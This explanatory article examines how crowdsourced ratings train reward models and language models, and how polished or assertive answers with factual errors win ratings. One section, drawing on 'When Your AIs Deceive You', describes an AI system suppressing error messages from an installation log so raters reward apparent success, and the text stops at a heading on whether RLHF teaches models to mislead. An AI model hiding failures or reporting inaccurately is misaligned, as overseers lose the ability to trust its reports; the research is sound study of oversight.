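# Rating Writing Quality, Factual Accuracy and Rater Expertise Separately in Crowdsourced AI Feedback

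## What do raters fill in, and how does it train a model?

In crowdsourced AI feedback, developers ask many people to judge the answers of a language model (a program that writes text), then train the model on their judgements. They rely on people because people easily recognise a helpful answer or a suitable tone, and nobody has managed to write a rule that does the same. However, people judge some qualities of an answer better than others. Someone reading about an unfamiliar subject can usually tell whether the text is clear, but may have no way of telling whether it is true. A single score mixes these two judgements, so one proposed solution is to collect them on separate scales and ask people whether they know the subject.

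Writing quality here means how clear, fluent and well organised an answer is, and how good its tone is. Factual accuracy means whether the answer's claims are true, which is independent of how well it is written. For example, a tidy, friendly paragraph that gives the boiling point of ethanol as 87 °C instead of 78 °C has high writing quality but contains an error. An expertise flag is a rater's own statement, attached to a rating, of whether they know the subject.

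### Raters and rating formats

A rater is anyone who scores model answers. Some are volunteers, such as the more than 13,500 who helped build *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset for training chat assistants. Others are crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or contractors and specialists whom developers hire directly or through a supplier. All of them see a prompt (the user's question or instruction) with one or more answers and fill in a form.

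The simplest form asks the rater to grade a single answer on one scale, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The scores show a developer whether two answers are both good or both poor. But raters must keep in mind what each score means, which is hard for some tasks. In an example from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), few people could say whether a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare deserves a 4 or a 5. Most could say which of two such poems they prefer, so another kind of form asks raters to choose between two answers. The choice records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much or whether both were bad.

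A single score and a choice between answers each record only an overall judgment of quality. A form with several labelled scales gives the developer more detail, such as separate ratings for clarity and politeness. The form's designers decide which qualities get a scale. If a quality doesn't have its own scale, it either influences the ratings on the other scales or goes unrecorded.

### From a choice to a changed model

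Training a model requires scores for far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore train a second model, called the reward model, on the raters' judgements to predict the scores of new answers. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r.

With choices as the raw material, the usual link between r and the raters is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

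P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will pick A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, and equal scores would give 0.5.

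Training compares that prediction with the raters' choices. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater picked, so it is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. The training program then adjusts the reward model to shrink the penalty, and the adjustment is larger when the rater picked the answer that the model rated less likely. A choice of B lowers the gap in proportion to 0.73, while a choice of A raises it in proportion to 0.27. These adjustments balance when 73 of 100 raters choose A, so the gap settles at 1 if raters vote that way.

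The calculation uses nothing else about the votes. If A is the friendly paragraph with the wrong boiling point and B is the clumsy but correct sentence, and 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the reward model scores A one point higher than B.

Reward models can also be trained on scores. Bansal and colleagues rescaled each 1–7 rating to a number between 0 and 1 and trained their model to predict that number, with the squared difference as the penalty. This method can use two answers with the same rating as training data. For the pairwise method, the researchers removed ties before training because the formula requires a winner.

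Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses r to change the language model. Kilcher and colleagues follow a recipe that OpenAI's researchers had set out a year earlier. Developers first train the language model on example answers written by people, then train the reward model. In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less so. This cycle repeats many times. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the language model can otherwise learn to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly. No rater needs to look at these new answers, because r stands in for the raters.

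A system can also use r without changing the language model, which saves the compute needed for further training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt and the system shows the user only the one with the highest r. Bansal and colleagues used this method with n = 64.

### The OpenAssistant form

OpenAssistant is a useful case because its organisers published the form, the guidelines and the data together. The full dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers wrote nearly all of the messages, including the assistant's replies, and a machine generated the other 8,576. Other volunteers then labelled the replies and ranked those written for the same prompt.

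Volunteers labelling a reply first said whether it was spam. They then answered yes-or-no questions about problems such as hate speech, personal information or the wrong language, and rated the reply on a set of five-point scales. The released data include labels for quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity and violence.

None of these labels records factual accuracy alone. Accuracy does come into the form in three places, each time in company:

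- The definition of the quality scale puts "factual accuracy and helpfulness" first, but the scale as a whole measures how well a reply follows the guidelines, which also cover politeness, formatting and spelling.
- A yes-or-no question on whether the reply is a bad one covers incorrect information, failure to engage with the request, and neglect of relevant parts of the prompt. A "yes" could mean any of them.
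- On the ranking page, volunteers could mark all the replies as factually incorrect. That option is about accuracy only, but it applies to the whole set and cannot single out one false reply among true ones.

OpenAssistant's dataset card includes a sample record for a machine-written story about the winter of 2035. Three people labelled the story, and the record gives their average quality rating as 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1. Votes of 2, 3 and 3 out of 5 would produce that figure, as would 1, 2 and 5. The difference hardly matters for a story, but if the text were a reply about medicine, a developer would want to know whether the score reflected bad prose or a factual error, and whether the lowest vote came from the only rater who knew the field. The developer couldn't tell from the average and the number of raters in the record.

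The guidelines were more careful than the form. Organisers told volunteers to research whether a reply was accurate, to ignore length and personal belief when ranking, and to place a reply that admits ignorance below a correct one but above a false one. They also told volunteers not to rate a reply if they were unsure of its accuracy. LAION, the non-profit behind the project, repeats this rule in its instruction page for the labelling task, *Classifying an assistant reply*. The rule is the closest the project came to an expertise flag, and it works only if people notice the limits of their knowledge. It also loses judgments that someone outside the field could still have made, such as whether the reply was readable.

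It is unclear how far volunteers followed this advice, because the published labels do not show whether a rater checked a claim or guessed. Volunteers could click a rating in a second instead of spending minutes looking up a claim. The project also gave them some reason to work quickly, since it awarded points for completed tasks and had leaderboards.

Kilcher and colleagues trained the reward models on the rankings, not the five-point labels, which they stored for later analysis. Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, so the team merged their rankings using a voting method called ranked pairs. This method counts how many volunteers prefer each reply to each of the others, then accepts the majority preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order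 is A, B, C. This is sensible for matters of taste, but if only the third volunteer looked up the facts, that check has no effect on the merged order.

RLHF had mixed effects on the finished models. In a contest judged by other language models, the RLHF version of the team's 30-billion-parameter model earned a rating of 1,068, against 979 for a version trained only on example answers. On a programming test, the RLHF version did worse, scoring 0.15 against 0.20. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the problem arose partly because raters ranked replies written by people, while the reward model later had to score replies written by a machine.

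### When scores and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues tested whether scores and rankings express the same opinion, as OpenAssistant's organisers seemed to assume when they collected both. They recruited 26 workers on Mechanical Turk to judge 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers graded the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called a tie. Both groups had the same instructions, to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the verdicts of three of them. They then converted the grades into choices, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4, and compared these with the choices made by the second group.

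| Outcome for a pair of answers | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats pick the same winner | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats pick opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs, so the paper's headline finding is that they conflict about 60% of the time. In most of the conflicting pairs, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner, which one would expect when one group chooses from seven grades and the other compares two answers directly. Reversals, where the formats favored opposite answers, are rarer but still make up about a third of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner.

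Different people also filled in the two forms, and raters disagree even on the same form. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three, they found 62.7% agreement, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. By that more lenient count, scores and choices agree about 63% of the time. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first compares one person with a group and the second compares two groups. Still, a good part of the headline figure probably reflects ordinary disagreement between raters.

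Having different raters fill in the two forms doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The researchers also had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, judge answers in both formats. Even with the same rater filling in both forms, the formats agreed on only 42% of over 42,000 comparisons, although outright reversals fell to about 9%. The format itself therefore seems to change the judgment, at least for a machine rater and for answers of similar quality. The human data also suggest that similarity matters, since the grades were furthest apart for pairs on which both formats picked the same winner.

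The study gives no good reason to prefer either grading answers or comparing them for the sake of accuracy, because its explanations of how the two formats differ come from a handful of cases. According to the abstract, people grade dense answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare. Yet in an example the paper discusses in detail, the workers who compared answers preferred the denser one, and the workers who graded marked it down for its density.

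The feedback format also affected how much better one reward model looked than another. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. Human judges who compared answers in pairs preferred Alpaca without a reward model to an older OpenAI model 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on scores raised that to 39.2%, and the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%, about twice the gain. When the judges graded answers singly, the gains were similar, at 5 points for scores and 4.3 for choices.

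### Later forms

Both studies date from 2023, and models have improved since. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue in *HelpSteer2* that older collections such as OpenAssistant's need updating to stay useful as models improve. Their dataset, from NVIDIA, has ratings on several scales for each answer. In 2025 and 2026 developers still collect choices, scores and written comments from people, and combine these with judgements from other models and automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

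Mercor, a company that supplies raters to AI developers, offers clients templates that give some idea of what a commercial rating form looks like. Under its undated *Example RLHF guidelines*, raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and then explain the ranking, including any trade-offs. The guidelines define accuracy separately, but the definition includes completeness, and the ranking still combines all three criteria. A developer could learn from the written explanation that the top-ranked answer contained an error, but a reward model trained only on the ranking doesn't receive that information.

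A second template, Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, separates the two qualities further. Its sample rubric lists factual accuracy under one heading and grammar, clarity and conciseness under another. But the rubric is for reviewing the raters' own work, not for scoring a model's answers.

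## Why does a single quality score favour well-written errors?

Raters notice good writing by reading, but they notice a factual error only if they know the subject or look the claim up. To a rater who does neither, an answer with an error looks the same as an accurate one. The rater still has to enter a score, so the answer gets full credit for its accuracy as well as its style.

### A worked example

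Here is an invented example with simple numbers. Two answers respond to the same question, and each deserves the following marks out of 5:

- Answer A is polished and wrong, with 5 for writing and 1 for accuracy.
- Answer B is plain and right, with 3 for writing and 5 for accuracy.

Raters give each answer one overall score, which they reach by weighing the two qualities:

overall score = 0.6 × writing + 0.4 × perceived accuracy

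The 0.4 is the accuracy weight, w. A rater who notices the error in A gives A 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. A rater who misses it takes A's accuracy to be 5 and gives A 5.0. Every rater gives B 3.8, assuming nobody mistakes a true claim for a false one.

A's average therefore depends on the detection rate, d, which is the probability that a rater notices an error. Each rater who notices takes off 1.6 points, so A averages 5 − 1.6d. If one rater in five notices, A averages 4.68 and beats B's 3.8. B wins only if d exceeds 0.75.

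| Detection rate d | A's average score | B's average score | Share of raters who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.80 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 4.68 | 3.80 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 4.20 | 3.80 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 25% |
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.80 | 0% |

The last column shows the result when raters choose between the answers instead of scoring them. Everyone who notices the error prefers B, so B wins the vote once more than half of the raters notice. For B to win on average score, more raters have to notice, because a rater who misses the error puts A ahead by 1.2 points, while a rater who notices it puts B ahead by only 0.4. But choices don't help much when few raters notice. At a detection rate of 0.2, 80% of raters choose A, and a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula would score A about 1.39 points above B.

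The threshold also depends on the accuracy weight, w. B has the higher average when d is greater than (1 − w) / 2w. With equal weights, more than half of the raters must notice the error for B to win. If w is below one third, the threshold is above 1, and A wins even if every rater notices. A well-written error can therefore win because raters miss it or because they give accuracy too little weight.

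A developer who sees only overall scores can't tell these cases apart. For example, a rater who notices A's error gives A an overall score of 3.4, the same as an answer rated 3 for writing and 4 for accuracy, even though A is entirely wrong and the other answer has a minor slip.

### How much do factual errors lower a score?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how far overall scores reflect factual errors. They asked four language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Including the reference texts that came with these tasks, they had 900 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten types of error each answer contained. These types included factual errors, refusal to answer, repetition,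 irrelevance and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request).

The researchers kept the groups apart because looking for errors can change how people score. They confirmed this by also asking the error-checking group for overall scores. For almost every type of error, this group's scores were more closely related to the errors than were the scores of people who had not seen the list.

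Hosking and colleagues used Lasso regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. This method gives each type a weight for predicting the score and shrinks the weight to zero if that type adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten types kept a weight above zero. Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. The other four types each appeared in under 1% of answers, so their zero weights don't mean that raters ignore harmful content or bad grammar. The weights changed little when the researchers removed each type of error in turn and repeated the analysis.

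The small regression weight for factual errors depends on both the accuracy weight w and how many raters noticed the errors. In the invented example, a rater who notices A's error takes off 1.6 points, but at a detection rate of 0.2 the average score drops by only 0.32, and a regression would estimate the smaller number. Mistakes in the error labels would shrink the estimate further. The regression therefore shows that factual errors had little effect on overall scores, but not that raters thought accuracy unimportant.

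The researchers also tested crowdworkers by pairing a normal answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated the swapped answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They were right to mark it down for relevance, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a poor first impression and then assumed that the answer contained other errors, a pattern psychologists call the halo effect.

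If raters wrongly see an error in answer B with probability f, its average score falls to 3.8 − 1.6f, and B wins only when d exceeds f by more than 0.75. A plain answer that gives a poor first impression could lose points for errors it doesn't contain.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language, and also collected answers with no such instruction, for a total of 1,500 answers. As before, one group of crowdworkers scored overall quality and another marked errors. A third group rated how complex each answer was and how assertive it was, meaning how confidently it stated its claims.

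A change of style might also change how many errors the model makes, so the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error to estimate the true rates. The table compares their results for factual errors with the crowdworkers', leaving out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error | Crowd rate divided by researchers' rate |
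|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 |

Crowdworkers marked about three times as many errors in the uncertain answers as in the authoritative ones, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the authoritative answers. Confident wording therefore led the crowd to judge the less accurate set of answers to be the more accurate one.

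The last column gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms, which would make the true rate lower. But the study also used the most common verdict among several workers for each answer, which can hide errors that only a minority noticed. For example, if four workers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, the combined verdict would record it only about 22% of the time, counting a tie as half. The detection rate for an individual rater may therefore be higher than the rate in the table. Even so, 30% is far below the 75% that answer B needs.

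These workers were also better placed to find errors than workers who gave overall scores. Their instructions explicitly mentioned factual errors and told them to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, and they received £0.60 for each pair of answers, twice the fee for overall scores. But median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes per pair reading the prompt and both answers, looking for every type of error on the list and checking any doubtful facts. Workers who gave overall scores spent less than a minute and a half. The workers who marked errors also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which, unlike most wrong dates, can be recognised from the text alone.

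Assertive answers also received higher overall scores. The correlation with quality was 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations do not show that confident wording caused the higher scores, because a good answer may also sound more confident. The rating form also labelled the assertiveness scale "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, so people could easily call an answer persuasive because they thought it was good. The hidden instructions provide better evidence, because the researchers controlled them. Answers written to sound uncertain got the lowest quality ratings, and answers written to sound authoritative scored slightly above those with no style instruction.

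Hosking and colleagues also tentatively suggest that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. It also changed its style more when told to. When asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that doing so might be illegal, but when instructed to sound authoritative, it gave a recipe. The main comparison was with Command 52B, which was trained on people's scores without the RLHF loop. However, the two models differ in size, training data and many other respects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, the company that makes Command.

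The error rates also call for caution. The models date from 2023, and the researchers served as their own experts, although they knew what they were testing and were not specialists in every subject. If they spread their 300 checks evenly, each style had only about 60 answers, so 12.5% means seven or eight errors. The finding about crowdworkers is more reliable, because they also marked fewer errors in more assertive answers when the researchers grouped the answers by how assertive they sounded, regardless of the hidden instruction.

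### Why easy reading can feel like truth

Lack of time explains why raters miss errors, but not why style affects which ones they miss. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, lists the questions people consider when they judge a claim: whether it fits with what they know, whether it is consistent and plausible, whether there is evidence for it, whether other people accept it, and whether the source is credible. Answering these questions properly takes work, and psychologists have found that people partly rely instead on processing fluency, the feeling of ease or difficulty they have when taking in information. People are somewhat more likely to think a statement is true if it is easy to process.

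Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read by changing only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearly visible ones more often than that. Colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, so the students seem to have mistaken easy reading for a sign of truth.

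That effect was small and may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies with statements in high and low contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the higher contrast made reading easier, but they were no more likely to judge those statements true. After combining their results with earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

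Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect has been studied much more. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gathered 182 studies, with more than 31,000 participants, of whether people rate statements as truer when they see them again. Wording can also make a statement easier to process. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people found a saying more believable when it rhymed, as in "Birds of a feather flock together" rather than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

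None of these experiments involved raters or language models, and a rater reading several paragraphs has more to judge by than the colour of a sentence. The experiments make it plausible that clear writing by itself increases trust, but they can't show how large the effect is in AI feedback.

Many researchers measure accuracy by asking evaluators for their impression. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, sampled 19 papers on language models from leading medical journals. In nine of them, evaluators judged factual correctness and completeness on rating scales. Elangovan and colleagues warn that fluent text could raise such ratings and lead researchers to conclude that a model is as reliable as a doctor. Their paper argues this without measuring the size of the error, but it shows that the problem extends beyond crowdworkers on short tasks.

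### Longer explanations and trust

The length of an answer can also affect how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three language models. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia questions.

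People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how often a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey to readers.

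People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models were right on only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice questions. Someone who expected a model to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident.

The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, however. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prepared nine versions of the explanation for each question and varied which version each person saw. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure".

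People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer. Across all three models combined, the results were 25 times more probable if long explanations raise confidence more than short ones than if length makes no difference. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The extra text didn't improve people's judgment. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar preference in their overall scores, which rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

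Confident phrases also had a strong effect. For all three models, people trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. This could be useful if the phrase matched the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a system by keeping only the judgments in which a confident phrase had appeared with a high probability or a doubtful phrase with a low one. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

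Recognising a doubtful answer didn't enable people to correct it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were not measurably better at judging the model's answers on it. For GPT-3.5, they scored 0.600, against 0.579 for the others.

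The participants judged correctness directly, so their task was closer to using an accuracy scale than to giving an overall score. Those with trivia questions were also told not to look up the answers, a restriction that many raters don't have. The results therefore describe what people do when they must rely on the text and their own knowledge, and provide little evidence about raters who check the facts.

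### When good writing is real evidence

Style can sometimes help raters judge accuracy. People who understand a subject often explain it more clearly, and careless writing can be a sign of careless checking. A rater with no time to look anything up might reasonably treat good writing as some evidence that an answer is correct.

Reber and Unkelbach defend a version of this idea with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Applied to a statement that is easy to process, it gives:

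P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

They focus on statements that have become easy to process through repetition, and assume that repetition works equally well on true and false ones. P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) then cancel out, and the formula reduces to P(true), the share of true statements among those a person has met. If most of them are true, it makes sense to lean towards believing an easy statement. In their illustration, 90% of easy statements are true, and people who accept 60% of easy statements judge 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of them correctly, which is better than guessing.

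This defence works for deciding whether to believe a statement, but a rater has to decide which of two answers is more accurate. Ease of reading helps with that only if true answers are easy to read more often than false ones. Suppose, as another invented example, that 80% of answers are true and 90% of the true ones are well written. If only 60% of the false answers are well written, good writing raises the probability that an answer is true from 80% to about 86%. If 90% of the false answers are well written too, the probability stays at 80%.

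Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to expect that, in everyday life, statements that are easy to follow are more often true. Each fact has one true version and many false ones, so people should come across the true version more often. True statements also fit together, which makes them easier to follow. But language models can write fluently whether or not they are right. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers found problems with grammar or spelling in less than 1% of answers. In the second, the researchers found factual errors in about a fifth of the answers written without a style instruction. When nearly all the answers are fluent, raters can't use fluency to tell which ones are accurate.

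Other features of style varied more, and one of them gives the counter-argument some support. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the answers in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language, so complex wording may be weak evidence of accuracy. But each group had about 60 answers, so the gap is roughly 11 answers with errors against 15 and could easily be chance. Complex language is also not the same as good writing. Simple words are usually easier to read, so if the gap is real, the more readable answers contained errors more often. Crowdworkers marked errors at similar rates in both groups, in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones.

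The raters in that experiment did respond to assertiveness, trusting assertive answers more, but the answers that sounded unsure tended to be more accurate. Hosking and colleagues noticed that these answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. They were safer to believe but not necessarily more useful, and a rater could reasonably give a longer answer a higher overall score despite its greater risk of error.

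People can learn to interpret such cues differently. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which participants first saw statements they knew to be true or false. For some participants, all the easy-to-read statements were false. These participants were later more likely to believe unfamiliar statements that were hard to read. They could reverse their habit because they knew which of the earlier statements were false, but a rater who never finds out which polished answers were wrong can't learn this way.

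## What happens to a model trained on such scores?

An error that raters miss can affect the reward model and then, through RLHF, the language model. Researchers can measure the first effect by having the reward model score answers whose accuracy they already know, and the second by comparing the language model's answers before and after RLHF.

It is hard to trace a model's fault back to the raters. A reward model might score long answers highly because raters did, because the longer answers in its training data were better, or because of a bias inherited from the language model it was built on. Most experiments show only what the reward model or the trained model does, so the link to the rating form is usually an inference.

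### Do reward models prefer polished errors?

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on answers in which style and accuracy can conflict. In one example, a reward model scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. A correct one-sentence answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. The same wrong answer with an extra phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that about 54% of raters would prefer the longer wrong answer to the correct one.

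The full test covers factual chat questions, maths, programming and safety. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote correct answers to the 129 chat questions, and the researchers then had it insert factual errors. People checked both versions. GPT-4o also rewrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Short chat answers averaged 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while detailed, formatted ones averaged more than 400.

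A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the correct answer higher than the wrong one, so guessing would pass 50% of the time. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in hard ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
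| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average of nearly 40 models, yet it did slightly worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. So did 12 others in the top 20. SOLAR, by contrast, did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones. It seems to favour plainer answers, so a preference for elaborate ones is not inevitable.

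These scores are weaker evidence about factual accuracy than they seem. The hard score is an average over all four subjects, and Skywork's scores of 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on programming pulled its average down. Skywork must therefore have averaged about 64% on chat and safety. "Style" in this test also means only length and formatting, not clarity or tone.

Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should make it easier to ignore style. But its correctness scores clearly separated good answers from bad ones only on safety questions, where one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. In maths and programming, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped, so a score labelled "correctness" doesn't necessarily measure it.

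### Newer tests of reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a separate test of factual accuracy. It has 475 questions that people had asked language models, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some errors were natural, and others came from models told to make subtle mistakes. Two language models independently judged each answer, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both agreed. They also checked a sample themselves.

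The leading reward models picked the accurate answer out of four between 67.4% and 87.2% of the time, while guessing would score 25%. Reward models can learn a good deal about factual accuracy, and they have improved at it. Skywork's 2024 model scored 69.9%, and a later one of the same size scored 84.6%. The results also depended on the training data. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, one collection of preferences gave better results on factual accuracy and another on safety.

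However, the wrong answers in this test weren't deliberately written in a better style than the correct ones, so a reward model could do well on it and still choose the wrong answer when polish and accuracy conflict. The labels may also contain errors that both judging models missed.

Researchers were still testing for this conflict in 2026. Both *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) and *BiasReducer* (2026) use RM-Bench. *BiasReducer* adds 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) presents a test that covers assertiveness and appeals to authority as well as length.

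Confidence seems to affect reward models much as it affects people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which reward models scored the same answer higher when researchers appended a higher confidence figure. Reward models could also score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Hosking and colleagues found a similar preference among crowdworkers, which makes it plausible that reward models learn it from ratings, though none of these results proves that they do.

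### Does a better reward model produce a better language model?

The effect depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-n sampling, using 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question in maths, programming and knowledge tests. Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. Of the benchmark's six parts, the factual one was most strongly linked to the results.

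The link was much weaker for RLHF. The researchers trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for the last stage of RLHF. Reward models that scored between about 50 and 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models. Some with higher scores were less useful because developers had built them on a different model from the one being trained. A reward model's accuracy on fixed answers is therefore a poor guide to how good a language model trained with it will be.

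Liu and colleagues looked at style directly by comparing four reward models with the language models trained on them. Language models relied less on length and formatting for their ratings when their reward models had better hard scores on chat questions. This would be expected if reward models pass their bias to the language models, but four cases are too few to establish it.

### When raters see only part of what matters

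Raters' inability to check a claim is one case of a wider problem that Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, people see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and rate accordingly. Training can then reward a system more for appearing correct than for being correct. In one of their examples, an AI system installs software and a person sees only the log, a text record of the installation. The system can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

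In a simplified example with invented numbers, each installation has a 50% chance of working, and the rater wants to give 5 for a success and 1 for a failure. A successful installation leaves a clean log, but so does a failed one with hidden errors. The rater suspects that one clean log in five hides a failure, so they give every clean log 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2.

A system that shows its errors gets 4.2 half of the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 2.6, while one that hides them always gets 4.2. Both install the software equally often, but training would favour the one that hides its errors.

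Making the rater more suspicious doesn't help much. If the rater thinks that half of all clean logs hide a failure, each clean log gets 3. The system that shows its errors now averages 2, and the one that hides them averages 3. Suspicion lowers both averages because the rater can't tell a real success from a hidden failure. The rater needs evidence that a hidden failure couldn't produce, such as seeing the installed software run. For a factual claim, that evidence would be a reliable source.

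### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

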